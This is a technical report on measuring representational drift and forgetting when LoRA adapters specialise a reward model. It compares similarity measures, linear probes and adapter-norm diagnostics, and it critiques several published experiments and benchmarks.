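The table shows four measures for the two-feature model. Procrustes similarity is the sum of the singular values of $Y^\top X$ divided by $\|X\|_F\|Y\|_F$. The CCA column gives the average squared canonical correlation, with a lost dimension counted as zero. Relative RMS change is $\|Y-X\|_F/\|X\|_F$, the size of the movement relative to the size of the original states.

| Change to the hidden states | Preferences under the old head | CKA | Procrustes similarity | CCA | Relative RMS change |
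|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflect the second feature | All reversed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Delete the second feature | All tied | 0.99995 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Replace the second feature with an unrelated one | About half reversed | 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.5 | 14% |
| Shrink the first feature tenfold | Unchanged | 0.71 | 0.77 | 1 | 90% |

CCA looks best here, failing only on the reflection. It finds the pairs of directions, one in each model, that correlate most strongly, regardless of how much the states vary along them. That helps with small features, but it also makes CCA invariant to any invertible linear transformation. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure with this property can't distinguish between representations at all once they have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, provided the inputs are linearly independent. With 4,096 dimensions, the developer would need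 well over 4,096 texts. Le and colleagues used both CKA and CCA to compare LoRA reward models with the language model they started from.

After the deletion, Procrustes falls about a hundred times further below 1 than CKA does, but still by only 0.005. *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) also gives some evidence against Procrustes. It perturbed language models and sentence-embedding models and measured both the drift and the loss of accuracy. When accuracy fell by less than 1%, Procrustes raised a false alarm 44% of the time, compared with 7.3% for CKA.

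Much of this gap probably comes from the choice of threshold, because Procrustes gives larger values for small perturbations. When Raju compared the measures across all thresholds, on models perturbed with LoRA-style updates, the AUROC was 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA. Raju prefers a third measure, Shesha, which correlates the rank order of the distances between inputs in the two models. Its AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.990. Raju attributes Shesha's sensitivity partly to detecting rotations, but the drift formula uses cosine distances, which rotation doesn't change.

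Relative RMS change is the only measure in the table that detects the reflection. It compares coordinates directly, which is valid when one model is an adapted copy of the other. But it ignores the direction of the change, so its value is by far the largest for the harmless change.

Another remedy is to keep CKA but compute it on the differences between chosen and rejected states, with one row per pair. These differences determine the margins, and shifts common to both responses cancel out of them, even if the shifts vary from prompt to prompt. If the large feature in the example encoded only the topic of the prompt, it would vanish from the differences, leaving just the feature that sets the reward. Replacing that feature with an unrelated one would then give a CKA of about zero instead of 0.9999.

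Centring can hide a change in preferences in this version, because it removes the average difference, which contains the average margin. Suppose every margin is between 0.1 and 0.3, and training subtracts 0.5 from all of them by shifting every difference by the same vector. Every preference flips, but centring removes the shift and CKA stays at 1. The developer can avoid this by skipping the centring, or by including each difference twice, once with its sign reversed, so that the average is already zero. Neither fixes the reflection problem, in which reversing the sign of every difference reverses every preference but leaves CKA at 1.

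### LoRA rank and scale in *The Geometric Canary*

Raju also used LoRA-style perturbations to measure how drift depends on the adapter, varying the rank and an "initialization scale" across 16 language models with 0.14 to 7 billion parameters. Drift here is $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ at the last layer, computed with the debiased estimator.

| Rank, with scale 0.01 | Drift ($1-\mathrm{CKA}$) | Scale, with rank 8 | Drift ($1-\mathrm{CKA}$) |
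|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| 8 | 0.016 | 0.02 | 0.050 |
| 16 | 0.036 | 0.05 | 0.176 |
| 32 | 0.052 | 0.10 | 0.324 |
| 64 | 0.088 | | |

The adapters appear to be random. Raju describes no training data, loss or optimiser for them, only the scale at which they were initialised. Untrained adapters could cause drift only if both of their matrices started with nonzero values, whereas standard LoRA starts one matrix at zero. The results are best taken as measurements of low-rank noise, not as a guide to choosing a rank, and they provide little evidence about preference training.

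Even as measurements of noise, these results are less consistent than Raju's text suggests. Rank 4 produced about twice as much drift as rank 8, and the other two measures show the same reversal, although the text says drift rises steadily with rank. The results also don't separate the effect of rank from the effect of update size, since a higher rank probably makes the whole update larger if each entry of the two matrices has a fixed typical size. Scale had the clearest effect. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.10 at rank 8 multiplied the drift by more than 20, while raising the rank from 8 to 64 multiplied it by 5.5.

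The same caution applies to Raju's experiment, which added increasing amounts of noise to 26 sentence-embedding models and found a rank correlation of 0.937 between CKA drift and the fall in accuracy on a sentiment task. Random noise damages everything at once, so almost any measure of its quantity will track the damage. Raju also fitted a new classifier to the altered states each time, which tests whether the information is still there, but a frozen reward head also depends on the information staying in the same direction.

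In real training, the effect of rank on CKA can depend on the task. *SliceFine* (2025), which trains small slices of a model's existing weights rather than LoRA adapters, measured CKA between the model's representations before and after fine-tuning at ranks 1, 3, 5 and 7. CKA stayed high even at the larger ranks on two paraphrase-recognition tasks, but fell as the rank grew on sentiment and grammaticality tasks, especially in the upper layers.

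### Wu's experiment: lower CKA, better answers

Wu trained a real language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and recorded CKA, direct movement and performance together. The model's frozen output layer corresponds to a frozen reward head. Wu taught the model one language after another to inflect words in seven languages, including Navajo, Armenian and Amharic, with 5,000 examples of each.

Wu tested three ways of storing what the model learned. In shared LoRA, Wu trained one rank-16 adapter on all seven languages in sequence. In merged LoRA, Wu trained a new adapter for each language and merged it into the model's weights before starting the next. The third method left the network's weights unchanged and updated only the model's existing lookup table, which is indexed by short sequences of tokens.

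Wu ran the model before and after training on 128 mathematics problems and 64 programming problems unrelated to the training. The hidden states come from the last token of the prompt, just before the output layer. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a reference solution, so a negative change is an improvement.

| Method | Inputs | Relative RMS change | CKA | Change in loss | Problems solved, before and after |
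|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Mathematics | 26% | 0.627 | −0.012 | 71, 68 |
| Lookup table | Code | 15% | 0.986 | −0.002 | 51, 55 |
| Shared LoRA | Mathematics | 97% | 0.366 | −0.100 | 71, 32 |
| Shared LoRA | Code | 39% | 0.896 | +0.080 | 51, 52 |
| Merged LoRA | Mathematics | 64% | 0.127 | −0.087 | 71, 94 |
| Merged LoRA | Code | 35% | 0.913 | +0.025 | 51, 55 |

On mathematics, CKA and direct movement give different answers about which LoRA method changed the model more. Merged LoRA has a much lower CKA, but its hidden states moved less. Neither measure predicts the loss, which fell for both methods. The model with the lowest CKA in the table solved 23 more problems than before, while shared LoRA, with a higher CKA, solved 39 fewer.

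Many of the errors behind these swings were answers that the marking program couldn't parse. There were 56 of these before training, 96 after shared LoRA and 33 after merged LoRA. Much of the change was therefore in the format of the answers or when the model stopped writing, not in its mathematical ability. As a measure of drift, a large change in hidden states showed that the model had changed, but not whether it had become better or worse.

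In the lookup table's results, CKA was 0.627 on mathematics and 0.986 on code, although the typical input moved by about the same amount on both, with medians of 13.5% and 12.5%. The 5% of inputs that moved most, however, moved by at least 58% on mathematics and at least 24% on code. A minority of inputs that moved a long way may have driven the mathematics score down, much as the ten displaced inputs did in the three-feature example.

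One of Wu's results is more favorable to CKA. Wu looked at places where the first token of the reference answer had been the model's top choice before training, and counted how often another token overtook it, which is the closest thing in the experiment to a flip. On code, where CKA was always at least 0.896, this happened at none of 60 places under any method. On mathematics, it happened at four of only ten places with the lookup table, nine with shared LoRA and all ten with merged LoRA. CKA was highest for the lookup table and lowest for merged LoRA. Direct movement tracked these changes less well. The lookup table moved mathematics states by 26% and the top token changed at four places, while shared LoRA moved code states by 39% and it changed at none. Ten places are too few for a firm conclusion, but CKA may be a reasonable coarse warning that some decisions have changed.

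Wu's main finding is that drift predicts forgetting when it is measured on inputs in the language being forgotten. For each language except the last, Wu measured how far the hidden states for that language's test inputs moved between the point when the model had just learned it and the end of training. Across six languages and three methods, this movement had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the rise in loss on the same language. An earlier run on Llama-3-8B, with some different settings, gave 0.71. Drift on unrelated mathematics and code inputs didn't predict forgetting. The lookup table had by far the least drift on those inputs, yet it forgot the earlier languages as much as shared LoRA did and about twice as much as merged LoRA.

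The correlation is between forgetting and relative RMS change, so it is evidence for the choice of inputs but not for CKA. It also comes from only 18 related data points, with one training seed and one order of languages. Still, there is good reason to expect the pattern, because a model that forgets a task behaves differently on that task's inputs. When a developer specialises a general reward model to medicine, the old task is judging general preference pairs, so those pairs are the right comparison inputs, in the format that the reward model was trained on. Drift measured on Wikipedia articles or other convenient text could easily be small even when the model's general preferences change.

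## Testing for preference information with linear probes

Developers train a linear probe on preference labels, so unlike CKA, it gives special weight to the features that determine preferences. The probe's accuracy on new examples shows how well a linear function can predict those labels from the frozen hidden states.

A linear probe's accuracy measures whether preference information can be read from the adapted states, not whether the reward model uses that information to score responses. The states may still contain enough information to rank general responses, but in a different direction from before or in one that doesn't affect the reward head's output. These two possibilities need separate tests.

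### Three tests and their combinations

Let $d = h_c - h_r$ be the difference between the chosen and rejected states in the starting reward model, and $d'$ the same difference after adaptation. Before adaptation, the developer fits a probe $v$ to general preference pairs by minimising $-\log\sigma(v\cdot d)$. The probe ranks a pair correctly when $v\cdot d$ is positive. After adaptation, the developer can measure three accuracies on the same held-out pairs:

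- **New probe.** Fit a fresh probe $v'$ to the adapted differences and count how often $v'\cdot d'$ is positive. This tests whether the information is still linearly available.
- **Old probe.** Keep $v$ as it was and count how often $v\cdot d'$ is positive. This tests whether the information is still in the same direction.
- **Reward head.** Count how often the adapted model's own margin, $w'\cdot d'$, is positive. Only this test measures the model's actual preferences.

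The probe is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss while the language model stays frozen, so fitting a new probe at the final layer is the same as retraining a linear reward head on the adapted states. The probe's accuracy therefore estimates how well the model would judge general pairs with a retrained head.

In the table, "high" means close to the score of the same test on the starting model.

| New probe | Old probe | Reward head | Likely reading at the final layer |
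|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The information is still there, in the old direction, and the model still ranks the pairs well. |
| High | High | Low | The information is in the old direction, but the head has changed, or something else now outweighs it in the reward. |
| High | Low | High | The information has moved to a new direction and the head has moved with it. |
| High | Low | Low | The information has moved and the head no longer follows it. Retraining the head could restore the ranking. |
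| Low | Low | Low | A linear head can no longer recover the ranking from these states. |
| Low | Either | High | The new probe is faulty, perhaps because it had too few training pairs. |

The last row follows from the head being linear. If one linear function of the final states ranks the pairs well, a properly trained probe should find another that does about as well. A low score for the new probe and a high score for the old one point to the same fault. At earlier layers, a probe can score low even when the head is accurate, because later layers can make the information linearly available.

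With human labels, a probe tests whether the model can still rank responses correctly. To test whether its earlier judgments are recoverable, including the mistaken ones, the developer can instead label each pair with the response that the starting reward model preferred. The reward head's error rate then equals the flip rate.

### Forgetting by the old head and by a new probe

These tests can give very different results. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier on ten tasks in sequence, each with ten kinds of object and its own output head. Accuracy on the first task was 82.2% right after the network learned it. After all ten tasks, the first task's head scored 20.8%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing, while a new probe trained on the final network's features scored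 64.8% on the same task.

Most of the apparent forgetting came from a mismatch between the features and the old head. Davari and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose features are the same but in a different order. The old head fails completely, although no information has been lost. They define representation forgetting as the drop in accuracy of a newly fitted probe, because such changes don't affect that accuracy.

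The old head's accuracy can also hide differences between models. Making the network four times wider hardly changed the old head's final accuracy (21.2%) but raised the new probe's to 70.5%. Anyone looking only at the old head would have concluded that width did not reduce forgetting.

In a shorter experiment with two tasks, accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 63.6%, while the accuracy of a new probe on the last block of layers fell from 85.8% to 80.1%. The CKA score was only 0.22 for that block and 0.31 for the block before it, where probe accuracy fell by just 1.1 points. These results suggest that CKA can fall a long way while most of the information about a task remains, although the CKA scores came from a previous study with the same set-up and do not describe exactly the same trained networks.

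For a reward model, the closest equivalent to the first task's head is the saved starting head applied to the adapted states. Training on later tasks did not change the image classifier's old head, whereas domain training usually updates a reward model's only head, so that head could adjust as the features change. But medical pairs would train it to adjust only to changes that matter for medicine, and the model could still get worse at judging general preferences.

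Whether 20.8% or 64.8% is the better measure of forgetting depends on what the developer plans to do. The higher figure is encouraging if they have old labelled pairs and are willing to retrain the head. A system that uses the adapted model's scores directly doesn't benefit from information that the head doesn't use.

### Training a probe on preference pairs

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects two earlier versions of the paper, which makes it a useful account of how this kind of probing can go wrong. Kirin used pairs of replies from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset to probe Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a language model that has no reward head and runs the same layers four times for each token. A linear probe trained on 32,000 pairs picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of another 8,000 pairs.

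Taking differences removes much of what the two texts share, as it does for CKA. But if every row is chosen minus rejected and every label is 1, a classifier with an intercept can be right every time by always predicting 1. One solution is to omit the intercept, as Kirin did, so that swapping the two replies negates the score. Another is to include each difference twice, once as $+d$ with label 1 and once as $-d$ with label 0.

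The two copies must stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. Kirin's first version did not keep them together, and the probe appeared to score 84.5%. With a random 80:20 split of the rows, about 80% of test rows have their mirror image in the training data. A probe that fits all its training rows automatically gets those test rows right, so it will score about 90% even if it has learned nothing general.

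Splitting by pair fixes this, but splitting by prompt is safer. Suppose annotators rank three responses to the same prompt as A, B and C, from best to worst. The difference A − C is the sum of A − B and B − C, so any linear probe that ranks A − B and B − C correctly must also rank A − C correctly. If A − C is in the test set and the other two are in the training set, the test is too easy.

Cutting long texts to a fixed length can bias the result the other way. The replies in HH-RLHF come at the end of a conversation, but Kirin's second version kept only the first 384 tokens. This made 615 of the 8,000 test pairs identical, in addition to 34 that already were, and the scoring counted every tie as an error. The probe's accuracy on states from all four passes rose from 56.5% to 60.6% when Kirin kept the ends of the texts and gave ties half credit. For a reward model, cutting off the end would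 also change the token from which the head computes the reward.

The test set must be large enough for the change the developer wants to detect. Kirin's 8,000 pairs gave a margin of error of about one percentage point, and 500 pairs would give about four. Testing both models on the same pairs makes smaller changes detectable.

### Length and other shortcuts

A probe may score well by detecting something that only correlates with preference. Response length is the obvious candidate, since annotators often favour longer answers and hidden states can easily encode length. Kirin tested some simple rules on the same 8,000 pairs. Choosing the longer response was right 51.8% of the time, and a classifier using differences in length and in the size of the hidden states reached 52.9%. The probe scored 8.6 points higher than this classifier.

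That rules out length as the whole explanation, but Kirin notes that it doesn't show how much the probe relies on length. A stricter check would use only pairs of nearly equal length, or report accuracy separately for pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter response. This matters for drift because adaptation might strengthen a length feature, in which case the new probe's accuracy would stay steady on ordinary pairs but fall on those where annotators preferred the shorter response.

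The developer also has to control for what the probe can learn. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can perfectly fit random labels on up to 4,096 pairs if the differences are linearly independent, so its training accuracy doesn't show that the representations contain preference information. Kirin mentions the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, in which a probe has to learn arbitrary labels. For preference pairs, the developer can randomly choose which response in each pair to label as preferred, then train as usual. Accuracy on held-out pairs should be about 50%, and a much higher figure means that information is leaking between the training and held-out sets. This check would probably have exposed the 84.5% as an error.

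More powerful probes extract more preference information from the same hidden states. A small nonlinear network that scored each reply separately reached 64.9% on Kirin's test pairs, about three percentage points more than the linear probe. A low score from a linear probe therefore doesn't prove that the information is gone, and a comparison between the starting and adapted models is fair only if it uses the same kind of probe and the same training pairs for both.

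### MRMBench and its baselines

The largest collection of probe scores for reward models is MRMBench, which Huo and colleagues introduced in November 2025. It covers six dimensions of preference: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The probes classify single responses rather than comparing pairs. For example, the easy version of the harmlessness task has two labels, harmful and harmless, and the hard version adds a label for minor harm.

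For each task, Huo and colleagues froze the reward model and trained a linear classifier on its final-layer hidden states at the end token, using roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses. They measured the classifier's accuracy on about 1,000 other responses. They tried four layers in each of two reward models, and the final layer gave the best results in both.

Some scores look like clear evidence of damage. The reward model UltraRM-13B scored 54.5% on the easy harmlessness task, against 78.1% for the listed baseline, Llama-2-13B-Chat. RM-Mistral-7B seemed to gain on helpfulness, scoring 70.9% against 60.0% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, without losing much on harmlessness, where it scored 67.3% against 68.6%.

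But the baselines are not always the models that reward training started from. Huo and colleagues group models by size and give most groups one or two baselines. The group with the Mistral baseline, for example, includes a reward model built on Qwen2. If UltraRM-13B started from a model without Llama-2-13B-Chat's safety training, it may never have had the information that it appears to have lost. The paper does say that GPM-Llama-3.1-8B started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. That model improved on all six easy tasks, with the largest gain on harmlessness, from 80.4% to 90.9%. But this change is the result of conversion, so it is not evidence about forgetting.

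The second problem is that many scores look like what you would get by giving the same answer every time. Three reward models of very different sizes have almost identical scores on all six easy tasks, once an apparent error in UltraRM-13B's row is corrected. Its last five scores seem to be one column too far to the left, with the helpfulness score at the end. Huo and colleagues print the same row in the version published at AAAI 2026. This report's table shows those scores in their likely columns.

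| Easy task | Commonest label in the training data | UltraRM-13B | OpenLLaMA-3B reward model | RM-Gemma-2B | Best of all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 53.1% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 90.9% |
| Helpfulness | 58.2% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 75.3% |
| Correctness | 60.4% | 74.5% | 74.5% | 74.5% | 77.2% |
| Coherence | 68.2% | 72.6% | 72.7% | 72.5% | 72.7% |
| Complexity | 86.6% | 90.9% | 91.1% | 90.9% | 91.2% |
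| Verbosity | 75.2% | 82.2% | 82.2% | 82.2% | 82.2% |

Probes that had learned something different about each of three unrelated models would be unlikely to agree this closely. A classifier that always predicts the most common training label would produce this pattern if those labels are somewhat more common in the test data than in training. Huo and colleagues report class counts only for the training data, so this is an inference, but the hard tasks support it. "Helpful" covers the same responses in the easy and hard versions of the helpfulness task, and RM-Gemma-2B scores 71.7% on both. For harmlessness, the most common training label is 1 in the easy version and 0 in the hard version, and the number of responses labelled 0 is the same in both. Always predicting the most common training label should therefore produce two scores that add up to 100%, and RM-Gemma-2B scores 54.5% and 45.5%.

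UltraRM-13B's score of 54.5% suggests that the probe failed to separate harmful from harmless responses. The hidden states may not encode this difference linearly, or the probe may have been trained too little. Huo and colleagues trained each probe for one pass through the data, which is about 95 updates for harmlessness, with learning rates of at most 0.00005. Kirin trained until the probe stopped improving.

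RM-Mistral-7B's apparent gain on helpfulness is also doubtful, because its 70.9% is slightly below the 71.7% a probe would score by always predicting "helpful". Its probe may have learned more about helpfulness than the baseline's, or it may have predicted "helpful" more often. Its correctness, coherence and complexity scores match the recurring values almost exactly. The finding that harmlessness barely changed holds only for the easy version. On the hard version, RM-Mistral-7B scored 79.3% and its baseline 72.0%.

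On coherence, complexity and verbosity, no model beats what appears to be the score for always giving the same answer by more than about 0.3 points, so these three easy tasks are almost useless for comparing good reward models. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each label, would avoid this problem because a constant answer on a two-label task always scores 50%.

Huo and colleagues also tested whether probe scores are related to how useful a reward model is. They trained ten reward models from two Llama chat models, using between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs, and used each to train a copy of the same language model by reinforcement learning. For every dimension, the probe score on the hard task correlated above 0.8 with the trained language model's win rate. With all dimensions combined, the correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench,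 two benchmarks that test pairwise rankings.

This is decent evidence that probes can help compare reward models trained in similar ways. But the ten models differed mainly in size and amount of data, and more data probably improves both the hidden states and the reward head. Domain adaptation could improve one and harm the other, which these experiments didn't test.

### Probes after preference training with LoRA

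Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, probed models before and after LoRA training on preferences. This is closer to the adapter question, but they trained chat models to generate better responses, not to output rewards. They used six methods on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, always with rank 16 and alpha 32. At each layer, they fitted a new probe to chosen-minus-rejected differences with symmetric labels, and they reported the best layer. They also had another language model grade the models' answers on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

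| Training method | Llama-3.2-3B: probe accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B: MT-Bench | Qwen3-4B: probe accuracy | Qwen3-4B: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 6.33 | 89.0% | 7.35 |
| PPO | 84.7% | 6.23 | 89.0% | 7.37 |
| SimPO | 84.6% | 6.62 | 89.1% | 7.33 |
| GRPO | 94.6% | 6.36 | 94.8% | 7.35 |
| KTO | 95.8% | 6.31 | 97.0% | 7.28 |
| DPO | 80.3% | 6.45 | 84.7% | 7.39 |
| ORPO | 78.6% | 2.12 | 85.4% | 5.41 |

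Probe accuracy gave little indication of the worst failure. After ORPO training, the Llama model's answers became very poor, but a newly trained probe still identified the preferred response 78.6% of the time. That was only 1.7 percentage points lower than after DPO, which left the answers as good as before. In Qwen, DPO had a slightly lower probe accuracy than ORPO but a much better MT-Bench score. KTO raised probe accuracy by 11 percentage points in Llama without improving the answers.

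The high scores for KTO and GRPO should be interpreted with caution. Sinha and colleagues took the probe's pairs from the version of the dataset that matched each training method, so differences between methods may partly reflect differences between datasets. The models may also have memorised some of those pairs during training. Sinha and colleagues also don't report whether they kept the two mirrored copies of each difference together in cross-validation, and separating the copies is what inflated Kirin's first result. Of these problems, only leakage could explain why such a damaged model still had a fairly high probe score.

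The failure is only an analogy for a reward model, because MT-Bench measures the quality of written answers, whereas a reward head ranks existing ones. In both cases, though, the hidden states retain information that the model does not use well in its output.

### Why a good probe score doesn't show that the head uses the information

In the earlier toy model, the head is $w=(0,0,1)$ and the difference between the two states is $(2, 7, 0.2)$. Suppose that in every general pair the better response has the larger second coordinate. The probe $(0,1,0)$ would then score 100%. But the head multiplies that coordinate by zero, so the reward model could still rank all the pairs wrongly.

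The same can happen in real models. Liu and colleagues' edits to reward heads flipped many preferences without changing the hidden states. Any probe on those states, whether reused or retrained, would therefore have given the same results before and after the edits.

Probes also score above chance on ordinary language models that have had no reward training. Kirin's model had no reward head, so its 61.5% probe score cannot show that a reward head used the information. Likewise, after adaptation, a new probe may be picking up information that the language model already had and the starting reward head never used.

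At the final layer, there is a direct way to measure use. Let $\hat v$ be the probe's direction, scaled to length one. The part of a pair's margin that comes from this direction is

$$(w'\cdot\hat v)(\hat v\cdot d').$$

If the developer removes the direction from both hidden states, the margin falls by exactly the direction's contribution. Even if a probe is very accurate because $\hat v\cdot d'$ is nearly always positive, the contribution is negligible when $w'\cdot\hat v$ is close to zero. Comparing the contribution before and after adaptation shows whether the head now relies on the direction more or less.

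Several directions may carry the same information, so a zero contribution shows only that the head does not use the direction the probe found. The developer can remove that direction, fit another probe and repeat until probe accuracy is near 50%, then see which margins have changed sign. Removing many directions may also delete unrelated information, so removing the same number of random directions is a sensible comparison. At earlier layers, the developer has to run the rest of the network after each removal, because later layers may respond nonlinearly.

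Huo and colleagues try to identify what a reward depends on without removing anything. They find the centres of clusters of hidden states for each dimension, such as harmlessness, and treat a response close to a harmlessness centre as one whose reward relies more on harmlessness. That doesn't follow, because the distance to a centre doesn't depend on the weights the head uses to compute the reward. The distances were still useful. Ignoring rewards for responses far from every centre raised a trained language model's win rate from 57.3% to 62.5%, while ignoring the same number at random lowered it to 54.3%. This is probably because the distant responses were unlike the material the reward model could judge well.

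The same distinction applies to reward models with several labelled outputs. *Do reward models encode what their labels claim*, an audit of the reward model ArmoRM posted on LessWrong, tests whether the hidden states distinguish the labelled qualities and, separately, whether each output measures its labelled quality. A "safety" output could fail the second test even if a probe could easily tell safe responses from unsafe ones.

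## Measuring the size and direction of the adapter update

Unlike CKA and probing, measuring the adapter update $\Delta W = (\alpha/r)BA$ requires only the saved adapter file, so it is the easiest internal check to run. However, it measures the cause of drift rather than the drift itself, and it is hard to work out how an update of a given size affects the model's judgments.

### Norms and effective rank

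The singular value decomposition writes the update as a sum of simple pieces:

$$\Delta W=\sum_j \sigma_j\,u_j v_j^\top$$

Each $v_j$ is a unit vector in the layer's input space, and each $u_j$ is a unit vector in its output space. When the input is $v_j$, the update changes the layer's output by $\sigma_j u_j$. The $v_j$ are orthogonal to one another, and so are the $u_j$. A LoRA update of rank $r$ has at most $r$ nonzero singular values $\sigma_j$.

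The Frobenius norm, $\|\Delta W\|_F$, is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, which is also the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, so it gives the biggest change the update can make to the output for an input of length one. Effective rank describes how evenly the update spreads over its directions. Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, calculate it as

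$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\log p_j\Big),\qquad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}.$$

An update with singular values 4 and 3 has a Frobenius norm of 5, a spectral norm of 4 and an effective rank of 1.92. An update with singular values 5 and 0.1 has almost the same Frobenius norm, but its effective rank is about 1.00.

The rank a developer chooses for an adapter can be much higher than the effective rank of its update. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa, a small language model, with adapters of rank 768. The effective rank stayed below 50 when they fixed alpha at 8, but was above 100 when they set alpha to twice the rank.

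An update norm of 5 may be large or small depending on the size of the original weights, so developers often divide the norm by $\|W_0\|_F$. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to watch this ratio. In the setting it analyses, weaker regularisation lets the model separate the new training examples by a wider margin, but it also raises the ratio and increases forgetting.

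The relative Frobenius norm can make a strong update look weak. Suppose $W_0$ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix whose singular values are all 1, so its Frobenius norm is 64. A rank-one update with a singular value of 2 has a relative norm of only 3%, yet for inputs along its direction it contributes twice as much to the output as $W_0$ does. Real weight matrices have uneven singular values, but they spread their norm over far more directions than a LoRA update can. Comparing spectral norms as well would catch the problem in this example, because their ratio is 2.

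### Computing the norms from small matrices

There is no need to build the full matrix $BA$, because

$$\|BA\|_F^2=\mathrm{tr}\big(B^\top B\,AA^\top\big),$$

and both $B^\top B$ and $AA^\top$ have only $r$ rows and $r$ columns. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer with $r=16$, forming $BA$ takes about 268 million multiplications, while forming the two small matrices takes about 2 million. Multiplying the result by $(\alpha/r)^2$ gives the squared norm of the update. The eigenvalues of $B^\top B\,AA^\top$ are the squared singular values of $BA$, so the spectral norm and effective rank come almost free. For a whole model, Davion and Rui add the squared norms of all the adapted matrices and take the square root.

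The separate norms of $A$ and $B$ are poor measures of the size of the update $BA$. Doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves $BA$ unchanged. If $B$ had a norm of 1 and $A$ a norm of 6, their norms would become 2 and 3, and the total would fall from 7 to 5 even though the model behaves identically. *Making LoRA Identifiable* (2026) describes the general case, in which the factors $BR$ and $R^{-1}A$ give the same update as $B$ and $A$ for any invertible $r$ by $r$ matrix $R$. Even before training, $A$ has a nonzero norm although the update is zero.

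### Equal norms with unequal effects

How much an update disturbs the model on general text depends on which inputs the layer receives. Let the rows of $X$ be the inputs that general text produces at one layer, and hold them fixed. The total squared change in the layer's outputs is

$$\|X\,\Delta W^\top\|_F^2=\sum_j\sigma_j^2\,\|Xv_j\|^2.$$

Each direction contributes its squared singular value times the squared projection of the inputs on that direction to the squared size of the output change. Wu derives this formula and notes that the number of directions doesn't appear in it. A rank-one update can do great damage if general inputs point along its direction, and a high-rank update has no effect on inputs orthogonal to all its directions.

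Suppose two rank-one updates each have a singular value of 1, so both have a Frobenius norm, spectral norm and effective rank of 1. The first responds to a direction that is common in general text, with $\|Xv\|=5$. The second responds to a direction that appears mostly in medical text, so $\|Xv\|$ is only 0.1 on general inputs. The first update therefore changes the layer's outputs on general text by 5 and the second by 0.1. Neither the norms nor the effective rank reflect this fiftyfold difference (2,500-fold in the squared terms of the formula).

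The change in a layer's output can't exceed the spectral norm of the update times the length of the input, so a small enough update is safe at that layer whatever its direction. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) proves a version of this for the simplest case, a linear model that fits one old example perfectly. After an update, the loss on that example is half the squared change in the model's output, so the spectral norm limits how large the loss can become. Some methods for training reward models penalise distance from the starting weights, which lowers this limit but doesn't control the update's direction.

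The disturbance is also not the same as a change in preference. Suppose, to keep things simple, that a layer's output went straight into the final hidden state and that a frozen linear head $w$ scored it. If $x_c$ and $x_r$ are the layer's inputs for the chosen and rejected responses, the update would change the margin by

$$\sum_j\sigma_j\,(w\cdot u_j)\,\big(v_j\cdot(x_c-x_r)\big).$$

The output side now matters too, because a large disturbance along a $u_j$ orthogonal to $w$ has no effect on the reward. The terms can also be positive or negative, so they can cancel.

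*Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) also finds that rank matters little, although it uses a different geometry. It models forgetting as a constant plus a term proportional to $1-\cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the smallest angle between the spaces that the two tasks' gradients span. Forgetting varied by less than 1% across ranks on synthetic tasks and by less than 20% on real benchmarks. If the coefficient is positive, forgetting is worst when the gradients are at right angles, which is hard to reconcile with a formula in which right angles mean no disturbance. Part of the explanation may be that disturbance isn't always harmful, since two tasks with closely aligned gradients can change each other's outputs a lot and both improve.

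Calculating the disturbance requires text, so it loses the main advantage of adapter norms. The developer has to run the starting model on general preference pairs and record the inputs to every adapted layer. The recording should cover all tokens, not just the last one, because attention carries changes at earlier tokens forward to the token that the head scores.

### Changes that arrive from earlier layers

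The formula assumes that each layer's inputs stay fixed, but in an adapted model only the first adapted layer receives its original inputs. Every later layer receives hidden states that earlier updates have already changed.

Wu's lookup-table experiment isolates this effect because every layer kept the same weights, so any measure of change in them would be zero. On the mathematics problems, the hidden states had moved by 0% after layer 1, which comes before the table, 9% after layer 24 and 36% after layer 48. Inside the last layer, the inputs to one unchanged block had moved by 22% and its outputs by 75%.

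Later layers can also shrink a change. With the shared LoRA adapter, drift on the same problems peaked at 139% at layer 36 and fell to 100% by layer 48. Wu proves an upper limit on the total, in which each layer's contribution is multiplied by the maximum amplification that every later layer could apply. If 30 later layers each enlarged a change by 5%, it would be more than four times as large when it reached the head. Adding up adapter norms over layers assumes that changes in every layer affect the reward equally, and there is no good reason to expect that.

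### Overlap with the leading pretrained directions

A cheaper way to take direction into account is to compare the update with $W_0$, which needs no text. Xiong and Xie (2026), in *OPLoRA*, assume that a weight matrix keeps its essential knowledge in its leading singular directions, meaning those with the largest singular values. They put the $k$ leading output directions of $W_0$ into the columns of a matrix $U_k$ and calculate the share of the update that lies within them:

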